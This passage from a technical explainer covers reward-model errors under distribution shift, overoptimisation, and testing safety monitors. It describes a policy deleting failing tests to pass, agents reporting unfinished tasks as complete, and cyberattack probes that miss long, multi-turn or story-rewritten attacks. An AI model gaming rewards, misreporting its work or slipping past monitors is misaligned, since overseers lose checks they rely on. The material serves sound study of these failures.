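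Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. An ideal preference model would give A a two-thirds chance against B and a one-third chance against C, whichever policy supplied the pairs. These probabilities are independent of the policy only for answers that appear in the training data.

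Munos and colleagues add that with finite data or an approximate model, a preference model may still depend on the data distribution, because it is more accurate where it has more examples. They expect it to depend on the policy much less than a reward model does. If so, a developer who trains in several rounds could keep the preference model and add new comparisons, instead of relearning the reward model each time. But the advantage comes from what the model would learn from unlimited data, and a preference model trained only on short summaries still has to extrapolate when it compares two long ones.

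### Behaviour missing from the training data

The guarantee for well-specified models also requires training data that determine every parameter. Suppose a developer trains a reward model for coding on solutions by experts and failed attempts by students. In these examples, the automatic tests pass exactly when the program does what the user asked. The reward model learns

score = w₁ × (tests pass) + w₂ × (program works)

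where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Because the two features always agree, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the loss. If the best sum is 2, the weights could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, and all of them fit equally well.

The policy then learns to delete a failing test. The tests now pass but the program doesn't work, so the score is w₁, which could be anything from full marks to zero. More examples from the same experts and students wouldn't narrow this range, and neither would reweighting the old ones, because none of them shows a deleted test. In practice, w₁ depends on details of training such as the starting parameters and which feature is easier to learn. The trace in Ge and colleagues' formula is undefined here, because I_S has no inverse.

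*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such errors with a similar formula:

reward = α × q + (1 − α) × s

In the reward αq + (1 − α)s, q is how acceptable an output is, s is a spurious feature that the preference data also reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If q and s are equal on every training example, the reward equals q whatever α is, so the reward model looks perfect on the training data. If α is 0.25, an unacceptable output with the spurious feature (q = 0, s = 1) scores 0.75, while a decent attempt without it (q = 0.6, s = 0) scores only 0.15. The paper also constructs a small example in which RLHF makes acceptable outputs less common, even though the reward predicted acceptability in training.

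Behaviours that are merely rare in the training data can also cause this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model may have to extrapolate whenever the policy finds styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the preference data. The policy may then produce confident false answers, superficial refusals or wordiness that the reward model happens to favour.

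The argument also applies to monitors. If a probe is trained on lies a model was instructed to tell, its training accuracy can't show whether it detects the lie or only the instruction.

### Selecting outputs by their score

Choosing outputs by score causes a further error, even if the scorer is right on average across all outputs. Suppose an answer's true quality Q and the reward model's error E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is S = Q + E, with a standard deviation of 1.41. If the policy writes 16 answers, the highest score averages about 2.50. The expected quality of that answer is only 1.25, because on average half of its score comes from the reward model's error.

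The general rule is

E[Q given S] = S × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

which equals S/2 here and follows the same arithmetic as the MOS slope in weather forecasting. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a version that allows for nonzero means. It requires Q and E to be independent and Q to be normal. It holds exactly if E is also normal, and approximately if E stays within a narrow range.

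Expected quality is still half the score under best-of-n sampling, because the selection uses only the scores. Answers that score 2.50 have an average quality of 1.25 before the selection, and picking one because of its score doesn't change that. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the highest score averages about 4.58 and the expected quality of that answer is about 2.29. Expected quality therefore keeps rising with n, and a developer who knows the rule can halve every score to get an unbiased prediction of quality.

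An idealised form of reinforcement learning also preserves the rule. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, maximising the reward with a KL penalty amounts to exponential tilting of the reference model:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(score / β)

Tilting multiplies the probabilities of answers with the same score by the same factor, so neither the mix of good and bad answers at each score nor S/2 changes.

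Real training adjusts parameters that affect many outputs at once, and it can lead the policy to produce kinds of answers on which the reward model makes larger errors. If the error variance rises to 3 and the distribution of quality stays the same, the correct rule becomes S/4.

| | Error variance 1 | Error variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the best of 16 | 2.50 | 3.53 |
| Expected quality of that answer | 1.25 | 0.88 |
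| Quality predicted by the old rule, S/2 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

The best answer's score rises while its quality falls, but a developer who still estimates quality by halving the scores would expect an improvement. To find the new rule for estimating quality from scores, the developer needs labels on the new policy's answers.

Gao and colleagues used a strong "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to test how quality changes with score. As they optimised harder against a weaker reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell. Under their rule, expected quality can only rise with the weaker model's score, so they conclude that the model's errors must break the rule's assumptions or that something else also contributes to the fall.

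A rare loophole can cause such a fall even if the policy never changes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 scores 10 but has a true quality of −3, and all the others follow the S/2 rule. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an expected quality of 1.18 and is a loophole answer only 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 answers, those figures become −1.05 and 63%. A developer who labels 500 random answers to check the rule has a 61% chance of seeing no loophole answers.

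### Bounds on the damage

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put an upper limit on how far a reward model can misjudge a policy. They assume that scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1. Let L be the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. For each output, let w be its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the training data. Then

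|average score − average true reward| ≤ C × √L, where C = √(average of w² over the training distribution)

The left side compares averages over the policy's deployed outputs, so it equals the size of the average error on those outputs. That average error is also the average of w × error over the training distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the root mean square of w, which is C, times the root mean square of the error, which is √L. If nothing has shifted, w is 1 everywhere and C is 1. Otherwise C is larger, and the bound is informative only if C is finite.

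Tang and colleagues call this term the reward shift error. Their full bound adds one term for evaluating the policy on a limited sample and another for clipping extreme values when estimating the KL penalty. Evaluating on more prompts reduces the sampling term but not the reward shift error. They also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in how the policy answers them. Separating these factors can help a developer find the source of a mismatch.

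For example, suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one output in 10,000. The true reward is 0 and the score is 1 for those outputs, while both are 0.9 for all other outputs. The root mean squared error √L is 0.01. If the policy shifts to producing only the overrated outputs, w is 10,000 for them and 0 for the rest, so C is 100 and the bound is 1. The actual gap is also 1, so no better bound is possible from C and L alone.

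This example also illustrates a result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025). According to Ackermann and colleagues, the paper shows that under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with large regret, which is how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. In the example, the best achievable reward is 0.9 and the policy that moves entirely to the overrated outputs earns 0, so its regret is 0.9 even though the reward model's training error is 0.01.

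How often the trained policy produces overrated outputs depends on the KL penalty. Under the tilting formula, their share rises only from 0.01% to 0.03% when β is 0.1. When β is 0.01, it rises to 69%, and the policy's average true reward falls to 0.28 while its average score rises to 0.97. The reward model and its training error are the same in both cases.

Developers can rarely calculate the bound. L depends on the true reward of each output, which typically can't be determined from pairwise labels, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. C can be very large for long answers, because w is a product over all their tokens. If each token multiplies the average of w² by 1.05, then C is about 131 for an answer of 200 tokens. Even if √L is 0.1, the bound is then about 13, although the gap can't exceed 1. If people wrote the training answers, nobody knows the exact probabilities needed to compute w.

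A large C also doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. A policy that starts opening every answer with an unusual greeting may have a very large C, even if the reward model ignores greetings and scores answers as accurately as before. A policy that has found a loophole in the reward model may have a much smaller C. Tang and colleagues conclude that a developer can lower the bound with more preference data or with data closer to the policy's outputs, but they don't derive how many labels to collect. A developer can't tell from C or L which outputs the reward model overrates, and has to look for them among the current policy's own answers.

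## Measuring a reward model on the policy's own outputs

To find out how accurately a reward model scores the current policy's answers, a developer has to label some of them and compare the labels with the scores.

### The procedure

The developer freezes the reward model and saves a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) at several points in reinforcement learning, including the start. Every checkpoint answers the same prompts with the sampling settings used in training. The prompts should be new to the reward model. People then compare pairs of answers from the same checkpoint, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them or how the reward model scored them. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people prefer. The developer compares this figure with its accuracy on the held-out set, the part of the original preference data not used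 for training.

The same people should also relabel the held-out pairs, because accuracy can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the reward model. As training narrows the range of the policy's answers, the two answers in a pair may become so similar in quality that people choose almost at random. If the reward model picks the better answer with probability a and a labeller does so with probability q, independently of each other, they agree with probability

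a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

If the reward model picks the better answer 85% of the time (a = 0.85), its measured accuracy is 78% when labelers are right 90% of the time (q = 0.9) and 71% when they are right 80% of the time (q = 0.8). Having two people label the same pairs helps detect this drop in labeler accuracy, because their agreement would also fall, from 82% to 68%.

Accuracy on pairs from one checkpoint also misses any error that all its answers share. Suppose the policy has learned to claim in every answer that it checked its sources, and the reward model overrates that claim. Both answers in each pair contain the claim, so the overrating cancels out and accuracy stays the same. To catch such errors, people also need to compare the checkpoint's answers with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. Their choices give a measured win rate, and the scores imply one:

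implied win rate = average of sigmoid(R(checkpoint's answer) − R(starting policy's answer))

This puts mean reward and true quality on the same scale, even though reward scores have no fixed zero. An overconfident reward model would exaggerate the implied win rate without any shift, so the developer should first rescale its scores to fit people's choices on the held-out pairs. The following invented figures show a pattern to look for:

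| Checkpoint | Accuracy on its own pairs | Implied win rate | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Step 500 | 74% | 66% | 62% |
| Step 1,000 | 73% | 78% | 65% |
| Step 1,500 | 71% | 88% | 58% |

By the last checkpoint, accuracy has dropped by only four points, but the implied win rate is 30 points too high and the policy has become worse since step 1,000.

Random samples can miss rare loopholes, so the developer should also label some of the highest-scoring answers. The developer should report those results separately because these answers don't represent the policy's usual output.

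### How many pairs to label

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of pairs needed in each set:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). Detecting a drop from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250 pairs in each set. With 250 pairs in each, the chance of detecting it is 24%. A drop to 65% takes about 330 pairs per set, and a drop to 73% takes about 7,500.

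The formula assumes independent pairs, but a reward model tends to get pairs from the same prompt right or wrong together, so it's better to use a new prompt for each pair. Testing on a held-out set and four checkpoints then takes 6,250 comparisons, not counting any needed to compare the checkpoints with each other.

### Experiments in which the true score is known

Researchers can avoid this cost when they can calculate true quality. Atari games, for example, keep the true score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score rose during training while the game score collapsed.

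Gao and colleagues adapted this design to language models. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised policies against those models.

They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score, which they set to zero at the start:

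best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes the gain from optimisation, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is at about n = 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000 and found them accurate.

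Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before its gold score fell. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, whatever their size. Training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement, but using four times as many new comparisons gave a substantial one.

A larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

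Their curves also show that KL divergence can't be used to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe KL limit found with best-of-n doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

The design has two weaknesses. The gold model and the models trained on its labels are the same type of reward model, so their errors may be more similar than those of a reward model and a person. The design also omits the errors people make when labeling, such as preferring an answer that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

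### What later studies found about the curves

Some training methods adjust the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the results of these methods also follow the reinforcement learning formula. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is clearer than the evidence for the formula's logarithm.

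Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model true quality as normally distributed across answers and prove that the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. More data raises it only slowly. If p is 0.01, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the limit by about 12%, provided that K is large enough not to matter.

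Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this model don't distinguish √log M from log M. For the two larger models, √log M fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise.

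All the answers in the experiment came from one fixed model, and the researchers selected among them or reweighted them instead of training a policy. That model also wrote the answers in the preference data, so the results describe the effect of stronger selection, not what happens when a policy learns to write new kinds of answers. A developer who used log(pM) to decide when to stop reinforcement learning would still need labels to check that quality hadn't already fallen.

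### Artificial shifts and another model's answers

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed prompts and responses separately to see which mattered more. They took an existing reward model for English summaries and translated its test data into French, Spanish and German by machine:

| Prompt | Response | Accuracy |
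|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the responses reduced the reward model's performance by 6.6 points, about three times the drop from translating the prompts, and also made its confidence less reliable. This suggests that a developer can't test for shift with new prompts alone. But a translated summary differs from the original in ways that a policy's own answers don't, so these figures don't estimate the drop during reinforcement learning. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, and caution that the original preference may no longer be right for heavily altered text.

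One way to detect the shift without labels is a formula that treats a pair of responses as unfamiliar if both its scores are low. It separated translated responses from English ones with an AUROC of 0.73. A threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pairs would also have flagged 71% of the familiar ones. The scores can give a weak warning that the outputs have changed, but they don't show how much accuracy has fallen.

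PRM800K is an OpenAI dataset in which people labelled the individual steps of math solutions written by a version of GPT-4. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a step-level reward model on this dataset and applied it to solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model. They found that even best-of-n sampling easily exploited the reward model's errors. They suspected that the difference between the two models' solutions was to blame, but didn't isolate the cause. They switched to training with labels estimated from PaLM 2's own attempts.

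### Robot reward models and failed attempts

Public robotics datasets are a clear example of clean training data because they contain mostly successful demonstrations. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models that score videos of robots. ReWiND learned from expert demonstrations and artificially altered versions of them. Dopamine is a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) fine-tuned to predict progress on a task. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score the video without further training.

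The test videos came from RoboArena, where several laboratories run robot policies on real hardware and a person scores each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues took pairs of attempts at the same task and counted how often each reward model ranked them in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would give 50%. All three reward models agreed with the human scores on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

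The models tended to reward visible progress even when the robot had made a mistake. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores.

These results show that the reward models are unreliable on real attempts at harder tasks, but not how much of the error comes from distribution shift, because task difficulty varies along with the shift. Tool use may be harder to judge from video regardless of the training data, and two attempts at it may be closer in quality. Separating these causes would require a baseline for each type of task, measured on held-out attempts like those in the training data, and the study doesn't include one.

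Tian and colleagues also tested whether examples of failure help. They used only GVL, because it can take examples in its prompt without retraining. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of failed attempts improved accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, where failures are usually easy to see. For pouring and tool use, the videos helped only when they came with a score for each moment, which gave a gain of about 10%.

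To get these moment-by-moment scores, the researchers ran GVL ten times on a pair of attempts and kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference. They used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. The improvement suggests a lack of failure data is part of the problem. However, the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment doesn't show that they would help on a new task.

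### Failed runs that look successful

Agents that operate a computer produce another type of misleading output when they report success without finishing the task. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs by agents from four model families on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 43% of the runs had succeeded.

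They then asked 27 vision-language models to judge the runs. The last column below shows the success rate a developer would calculate from each judge's verdicts, given its errors and the true rate of 43%:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Success rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 42% |
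| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 95.5% | 74.0% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 74% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are nearly equally accurate as judges, but one estimates the success rate almost correctly and the other overstates it by 13 points. An agent trained against the judge that overstates it would have more to gain from runs that only look successful. Most judges overstated the success rate, and two-thirds of the errors across all 27 were unfinished tasks accepted as complete.

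Sun and colleagues traced the problem to the agent's written account of its actions. Removing the account changed 22.7% of the judge's verdicts, whereas changing which screenshots the judge received changed only 5% to 7%. Removing the account also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, so it isn't a solution.

Most of the judges are general models prompted with instructions, so they have no original training set to compare with. The study therefore measures error on agents' real outputs, but not how much accuracy is lost because of shift. Average accuracy falls to 52% on its hard subset of 284 runs, but that drop doesn't measure the effect of shift either. Sun and colleagues chose those runs mostly from cases on which the human labellers disagreed, so a large drop was likely even without a change in the type of output.

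### Training on one kind of evidence and testing on another

A cross-table gives a cleaner comparison. Researchers train a separate reward model on each data source and test every model on every source. If matching the training and test sources matters, each model should do best on the source it was trained on.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a table for reward models that judge AI-written websites. Each reward model's input includes a recording of a program using the website. The program clicks at random, plans all its actions in advance, or chooses each action based on the result of the previous one. The websites and human preferences stay the same throughout, so the table tests a change in the evidence about an output, not a change in the policy that wrote it.

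| Recordings used in training | Tested on random clicks | Tested on planned actions | Tested on step-by-step actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicks | 67.95% | 68.05% | 68.85% |
| Planned actions | 67.72% | 69.03% | 68.67% |
| Step-by-step actions | 67.29% | 68.39% | 70.07% |

In every column, the reward model trained on matching recordings has the highest accuracy, but its lead over the others is at most 1.4 points. The quality of the recordings also matters. The model trained on random clicks does almost a point better on step-by-step recordings than on random-click recordings, probably because the step-by-step ones show more of how the website works.

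Chi and colleagues call these results exploratory because each row comes from a single selected model. With about 6,850 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, not counting differences between training runs. The table therefore supports at most a small benefit from matching.

In a better replicated test, Chi and colleagues kept their reward models for games fixed and replaced recordings made by GPT-5.4 Mini with recordings made by Qwen3.5-27B. Accuracy, averaged over five or ten training runs per model size, fell by 2.7 to 3.1 points at three sizes. They attribute the drop to weaker recordings from Qwen. It could also come from the mismatch between training and test recordings, because they report no reward models trained on Qwen's recordings.

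### Why accuracy doesn't determine how training turns out

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed set of answer pairs with known preferences. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores are a good guide for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and it advises developers to use the top model's training recipe in their own setup instead of using the finished model. A reward model trained this way can start from the developer's own language model and learn from that model's answers, which reduces the mismatch with the policy.

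The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that reward models with higher benchmark scores didn't necessarily produce better models after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results among the top reward models. This doesn't mean that developers should prefer inaccurate reward models, because accuracy can help across the full range of models even if the correlation is negative within a narrow group of good ones.

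Benchmark accuracy is an imperfect guide partly because the benchmark's answers come from other models. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs would be imperfect too, because it measures only which answer the reward model scores higher, not by how much.

For example, suppose the policy has two possible answers to each prompt and writes each half the time, and one is better by 1 point. Reward model A always gives the better answer the higher score, but only by 0.1. Reward model B gives it a lead of 1 on 80% of prompts and puts it behind by 1 on the rest. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update changes the log odds between the two answers in proportion to

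p × (1 − p) × (difference in score)

where p is the probability of the better answer. With A, this comes to 0.025 on every prompt. With B it is 0.25 in the right direction on 80% of prompts and 0.25 in the wrong direction on 20%, for an average of 0.15. True quality therefore rises six times as fast with B at first, although A has an accuracy of 100% and B only 80%. With enough training A would overtake B, which teaches the policy the worse answer on a fifth of the prompts.

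Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model's scores vary little across the answers a policy writes, however accurate the reward model is. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can produce a better policy in the same number of steps. Because the variance depends on the policy's answers, a reward model that works well for one policy may work poorly for another.

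Multiplying A's scores by ten would fix the problem in this example, and some training algorithms effectively do this by dividing the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. But rescaling doesn't help if the policy almost never writes the better answer. When p is 0.001, most batches of sampled answers contain only the worse answer, so there is no difference in score to enlarge.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related result from question-answering experiments, in which moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. Reward models that differ in accuracy may also differ in how widely their scores vary, so this result doesn't show that errors are useful.

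The pattern of a reward model's errors matters as well as its accuracy. Suppose two reward models each rank 80% of pairs of the policy's outputs correctly. One makes scattered errors, while the other is wrong whenever the worse answer is longer. The scattered errors push the policy in different directions and partly cancel, but the second model pushes it towards longer answers on every prompt where length and quality conflict.

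Chi and colleagues found a difference of this sort when they trained two policies to build websites, one against a reward model that judged websites from their code and the other against one that judged them only from recordings. The code-based reward model agreed with human preferences on 69.7% of pairs, and the recording-based ones on no more than about 69%. Yet the policy trained against the recording-based model wrote 35.7% less code than the other policy, and its websites built successfully 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.3%.

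Both reward models had learned only from websites that built successfully, so Chi and colleagues added fixed penalties for failed builds instead of relying on the models' scores. They trained one policy with each reward model, and a successful build is only part of what users want from a website. Even so, a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the code-based reward model. A developer can test the outcome directly by briefly training a policy with each candidate and comparing the resulting policies blind, which takes only a few hundred labels if the difference is large.

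## Testing a monitor under deployment conditions

Almost any pair of the policy's answers is useful for testing a reward model, but a monitor is meant to detect something rare, so a random sample of outputs is nearly all harmless. Developers can use that sample to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, but they learn very little from it about what the monitor misses. They therefore also need a set of bad cases, and both sets should resemble what the monitor will process in deployment.

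### Building the test sets

To measure false alarms, the developer samples recent traffic at random from every product in which the monitor will run. Few of these cases will look like misbehaviour, so it's worth adding hard negatives, harmless cases that closely resemble bad ones. For a cyberattack monitor, these might be students' questions about past breaches or requests to check code for flaws. The developer should report the two false positive rates separately, because the random sample predicts the total number of false alarms and the hard negatives show which legitimate users would trigger them.

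The best cases for measuring a monitor's misses are natural ones, which the policy or its users produced without anyone staging them. These can come from user reports, incident investigations and logs of an agent's actions, but not from the monitor's own alarms, which cover only the cases it caught. Staged cases can fill the gaps if the developer reports them separately.

Each difference between training and use then needs its own set of harmless and bad cases:

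| What changes | How to build the set |
|---|---|
| Length | Put the same requests in short and long prompts |
| Number of turns | Spread the same request over several turns |
| Task | Leave one type of task out of training and test on it |
| Model version | Run the new version on the same prompts and collect its own outputs and activations |

An overall miss rate can hide a monitor's failure on one type of attack. If a monitor misses 5% of 900 short attacks and 90% of 100 long ones, its overall miss rate is 13.5%, which doesn't reflect its performance on either group.

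The developer should set the threshold before looking at the test results and count errors in the unit that people will review. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns would flag 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations if its errors were independent.

### What a few bad cases can show

Suppose the monitor misses none of n bad cases. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate m at which so good a result would still occur 5% of the time:

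(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor catches all 20 harmful outputs in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it catches all 100 in a larger test, the upper bound is 3%. For larger samples with no misses, the bound is about 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 harmful outputs. A single miss in 20 raises the bound from 14% to 22%. The same formula applies to false alarms, and harmless outputs are much easier to find. If the monitor flags none of 3,000 harmless outputs, the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 0.1%.

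These bounds assume independent cases. Twenty steps from one agent's run, or twenty rewordings of one attack, may provide little more evidence than one case.

A developer with no collection of natural cases can look for misses among the outputs that the monitor didn't flag. The monitor in the first section flagged 575 of 10,000 outputs, and 80 of those flagged were bad. Suppose reviewers check all 575 alarms and a random 1,000 of the 9,425 unflagged outputs, and find two bad outputs in the unflagged sample. Scaled up to all the unflagged outputs, this suggests about 19 misses and a miss rate of 19%. But two cases in 1,000 are compatible with anything from 2 to 68 misses in total, so the miss rate could still be anywhere from 3% to 46% after reviewers have read 1,575 outputs.

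### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with separate sets for several of these shifts. Their probes monitor what users send and not what the model writes, so the shifts are in users' prompts. The sets were:

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
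| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers used the validation data to set each probe's threshold and to pick the best of 100 training runs. No prompt appeared in more than one column. The ordinary short prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another, with only non-coding prompts in validation and only coding prompts in the test. The researchers made the ordinary long prompts by attaching whole code repositories to real coding questions, so these were partly artificial.

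Probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones because of how they combine the scores of individual tokens. For example, suppose an attack consists of 50 tokens that score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and a combined score above 0 raises an alarm. A probe can average the scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, in this example 400 times as much. A probe can also use only the highest score.

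| Method | Attack in 200 tokens | Attack in 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.75 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 9.92 | −0.76 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

In the long prompt, the harmless tokens outweigh the attack even with attention weighting, because there are 18,000 of them for every attack token. Taking the maximum token score avoids this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 200 tokens has a 0.02% chance of raising an alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

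Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise design, which takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A long prompt can't dilute an attack that fills a window, and a stray high-scoring token may not raise its window's average much.

Their measured error rates show the same pattern:

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
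|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with average | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe switched to maximum after training | 1.9% | 8.4% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Probe trained and used with maximum | 0.3% | 15.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
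| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

A developer who tested the linear probe only on short prompts would expect it to miss 14% of attacks, but it misses nearly all attacks in long prompts. Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The choice of design affected test error far more than random variation between training runs did. Picking the best of 100 runs lowered the overall error by an average of 0.8 percentage points, while a typical run of the best design had an error 3.9 points lower than a typical run of the linear probe.

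Other shifts remained difficult for the selected probe, which missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training mixture contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may be part of the reason. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash (2.4% versus 8.7%), but it missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, twice Flash's rate.

The overall test error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This error was 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash. The paper's text claims that a variant of the probe outperformed all the language models, but the reported error for that variant is 2.50%, which is also worse than Flash. The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

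Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts a prompt in response to the defence. The story set is a mild version of such an attack, since Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each prompt only once. A persistent attacker could do better than 42%.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. In their main result, about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone. A cascade could outperform Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash misjudged.

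The cost saving is much clearer than the accuracy gain. Most of the error bars overlap. The cost curve comes from trying many thresholds and plotting the test results, which may make its best point look slightly too good.

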